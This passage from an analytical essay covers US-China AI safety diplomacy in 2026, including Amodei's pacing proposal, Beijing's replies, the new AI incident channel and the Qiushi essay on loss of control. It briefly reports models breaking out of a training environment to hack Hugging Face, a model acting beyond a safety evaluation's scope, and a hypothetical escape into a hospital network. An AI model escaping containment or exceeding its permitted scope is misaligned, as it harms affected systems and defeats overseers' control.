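The May agreement did not move Beijing closer to the scientists' assessment of the risk or to the institutions they proposed to address it. The leaders reopened a channel that had existed two years earlier but did not publicly settle what their officials would discuss in it.

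### The response to the pacing proposal

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He wanted developers to slow work on the most capable models so that safety research could catch up, and wrote that this would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible and still supported export controls on advanced chips, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

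On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, after spending years narrowing the gap with American models. Local governments in China were offering AI businesses funding and cheaper rents, and the latest Five-Year Plan treats the spread of AI as a main route to growth.

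Beijing had a clear reason to dislike this particular offer, since if both countries slow down equally while the chip controls stay in place, whoever is behind stays behind. The rebuke therefore does not show that Chinese officials would reject pacing on equal terms. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how Trump himself had rejected calls to slow frontier development, so Chinese officials also had little reason to volunteer restraint.

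Even so, the ministry could have made a counter-offer, such as agreeing to discuss a joint limit on self-improving systems if Washington dropped the chip controls. The published remarks contain no counter-offer, although one like this would have carried little risk for Beijing. Washington would almost certainly have refused, and China would have looked like the more responsible power.

At about the same time, TC260 released the third version of its safety framework, which covers risks from autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models and recursive self-improvement. The News International quotes Gabriel Wagner, probably of Concordia AI, as seeing "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment added that Chinese regulators had shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.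 She doubted that either government was ready for a real loss of control.

In the same month, Beijing moved towards the scientists' view of the problem but rejected the proposed solution. Yao and Zhang had gone much further than Amodei by joining the call to prohibit superintelligence. Anyone who had used their signatures to predict the ministry's response would have been badly wrong.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

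The first session of the revived dialogue was part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had discussed AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but few of them know how to test whether a model can deceive its evaluators. Xiao describes a gap in both countries between the companies and universities that understand frontier risks and the officials who have authority over them.

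During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both said they would discuss "risks and benefits". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as light on details.

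The channel is the closest Beijing came in 2026 to what the scientists had proposed. In Venice they had asked for joint emergency planning, and in London for shared warnings of attacks. But public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Such incidents have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, helped contain them. Researchers also found Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acting outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

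If a Chinese model escaped from a test and entered an American hospital's network, a warning to Washington would depend on the developer first telling Beijing. The filing rules do not require companies to report what an unreleased model does in tests. An official would then have to decide, with no published threshold, that the incident was serious enough for a warning. Finally, Washington would have to believe that it was an accident. Xiao is particularly worried about this last step, because a government that distrusts its rival may mistake a malfunction for an attack.

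Even a well-designed channel can fail if nobody answers. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A warning about an escaped AI model could arrive at an equally awkward moment.

Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) records that on 28 September a foreign reporter asked the ministry whether China was changing its position, since the new arrangement seemed to follow the narrower American preference for safety talks and warnings. Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. He did not treat the bilateral channel as a substitute for broader institutions or as a first step towards inspections.

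The September agreement moved Beijing slightly closer to the international oversight the scientists endorsed, but not to their view of AI's dangers, because its phrase "risks and benefits" could refer to almost anything.

### The *Qiushi* essay and the Shenzhen meeting

Chinese official language on AI risk became much stronger in November. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

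The *Qiushi* essay is a clear move towards the scientists' diagnosis. When the Ditchley signatories wrote of an existential risk in 2023, their language was far from that of official texts, but three years later a similar warning appeared in the Party journal. Officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the Party's thinking, but its essays are not orders to ministries. Alarm about self-improving AI also does not commit the Party to international audits, and could just as well lead the Chinese state to tighten its control of Chinese laboratories.

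Other official remarks that month were more familiar. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and to ideological dividing lines in AI after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. She spoke on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen.

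Bessent expected the two countries to use that meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would match one of the scientists' most practical requests, that leading countries build up their ability to evaluate models.

According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Human control was already Chinese policy, but here Xi presented it to an American president as a joint task, which is a modest further step towards the diagnosis.

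He did not move towards the remedy. Xinhua's account does not mention a testing exchange, a threshold for alerts or the round of the dialogue planned for November, which had still not taken place two days earlier. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their meeting lasted about an hour and left the dispute over chips unresolved. Ng expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

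### What Chinese experts want from the talks

Several Chinese specialists prefer narrow technical cooperation to new institutions. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests emergency contact points, a joint working group on testing and voluntary lists of cyberattacks that both sides would rule out. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers and work out acceptable red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, but acknowledges that verification is difficult. Others are more suspicious of safety proposals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange. According to Kimmel, a recent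 commentary in Chinese state media went further and accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei combined his pacing proposal with support for chip controls. Xiao and Cai still want cooperation, but through reciprocal arrangements with a limited scope, which is roughly what the two governments announced in September. So far, these experts' views on institutions have matched official conduct more closely than the boldest IDAIS statements have.

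People who attend unofficial dialogues may also be too optimistic about what governments will do. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups considered cooperation valuable. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software, while the participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the scores mean little. The difference is still plausible, because former officials have watched Chinese and American negotiators fail for reasons unrelated to the subject under discussion. Beijing suspended talks on climate change, for example, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan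 in 2022.

### Binding limits remain untested

The official record of 2026 better fits the sceptical reading on institutions. Chinese officials could have proposed a verifiable red line or a right of inspection in May, September and November, but no public account shows that they did. They accepted a dialogue and a channel for warnings, both of which leave Beijing free to decide what to disclose.

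The sceptics' case is weaker on the danger itself. TC260 and *Qiushi* have taken up self-improving AI and loss of control, which they would hardly have done if the signatories had been a marginal group with imported worries. The signatures were an early sign of how official thinking about risk would develop, whether or not they influenced it. Foreign governments could reasonably treat new warnings from Yao or Xue as a hint of what may soon worry Chinese officials, but not as a sign that those officials will also adopt the scientists' solutions.

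An important gap in this evidence is that Washington did not offer Beijing a binding limit in 2026 that would have applied equally to both countries. The Straits Times reported that after the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that doesn't volunteer concessions has not revealed its final position, especially when its rival has ruled out making the same ones. Negotiators also keep their most serious offers secret.

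A fair test would be an American proposal that set the same capability limit for both countries, gave Chinese experts an equal part in designing the checks and did not depend on keeping China's chips inferior. If Beijing refused even that, the hopeful reading would be very hard to defend. The two governments could already try a smaller test by publishing the kinds of incident that require a warning and naming the offices that must send it, which would not require either to reveal commercial secrets.
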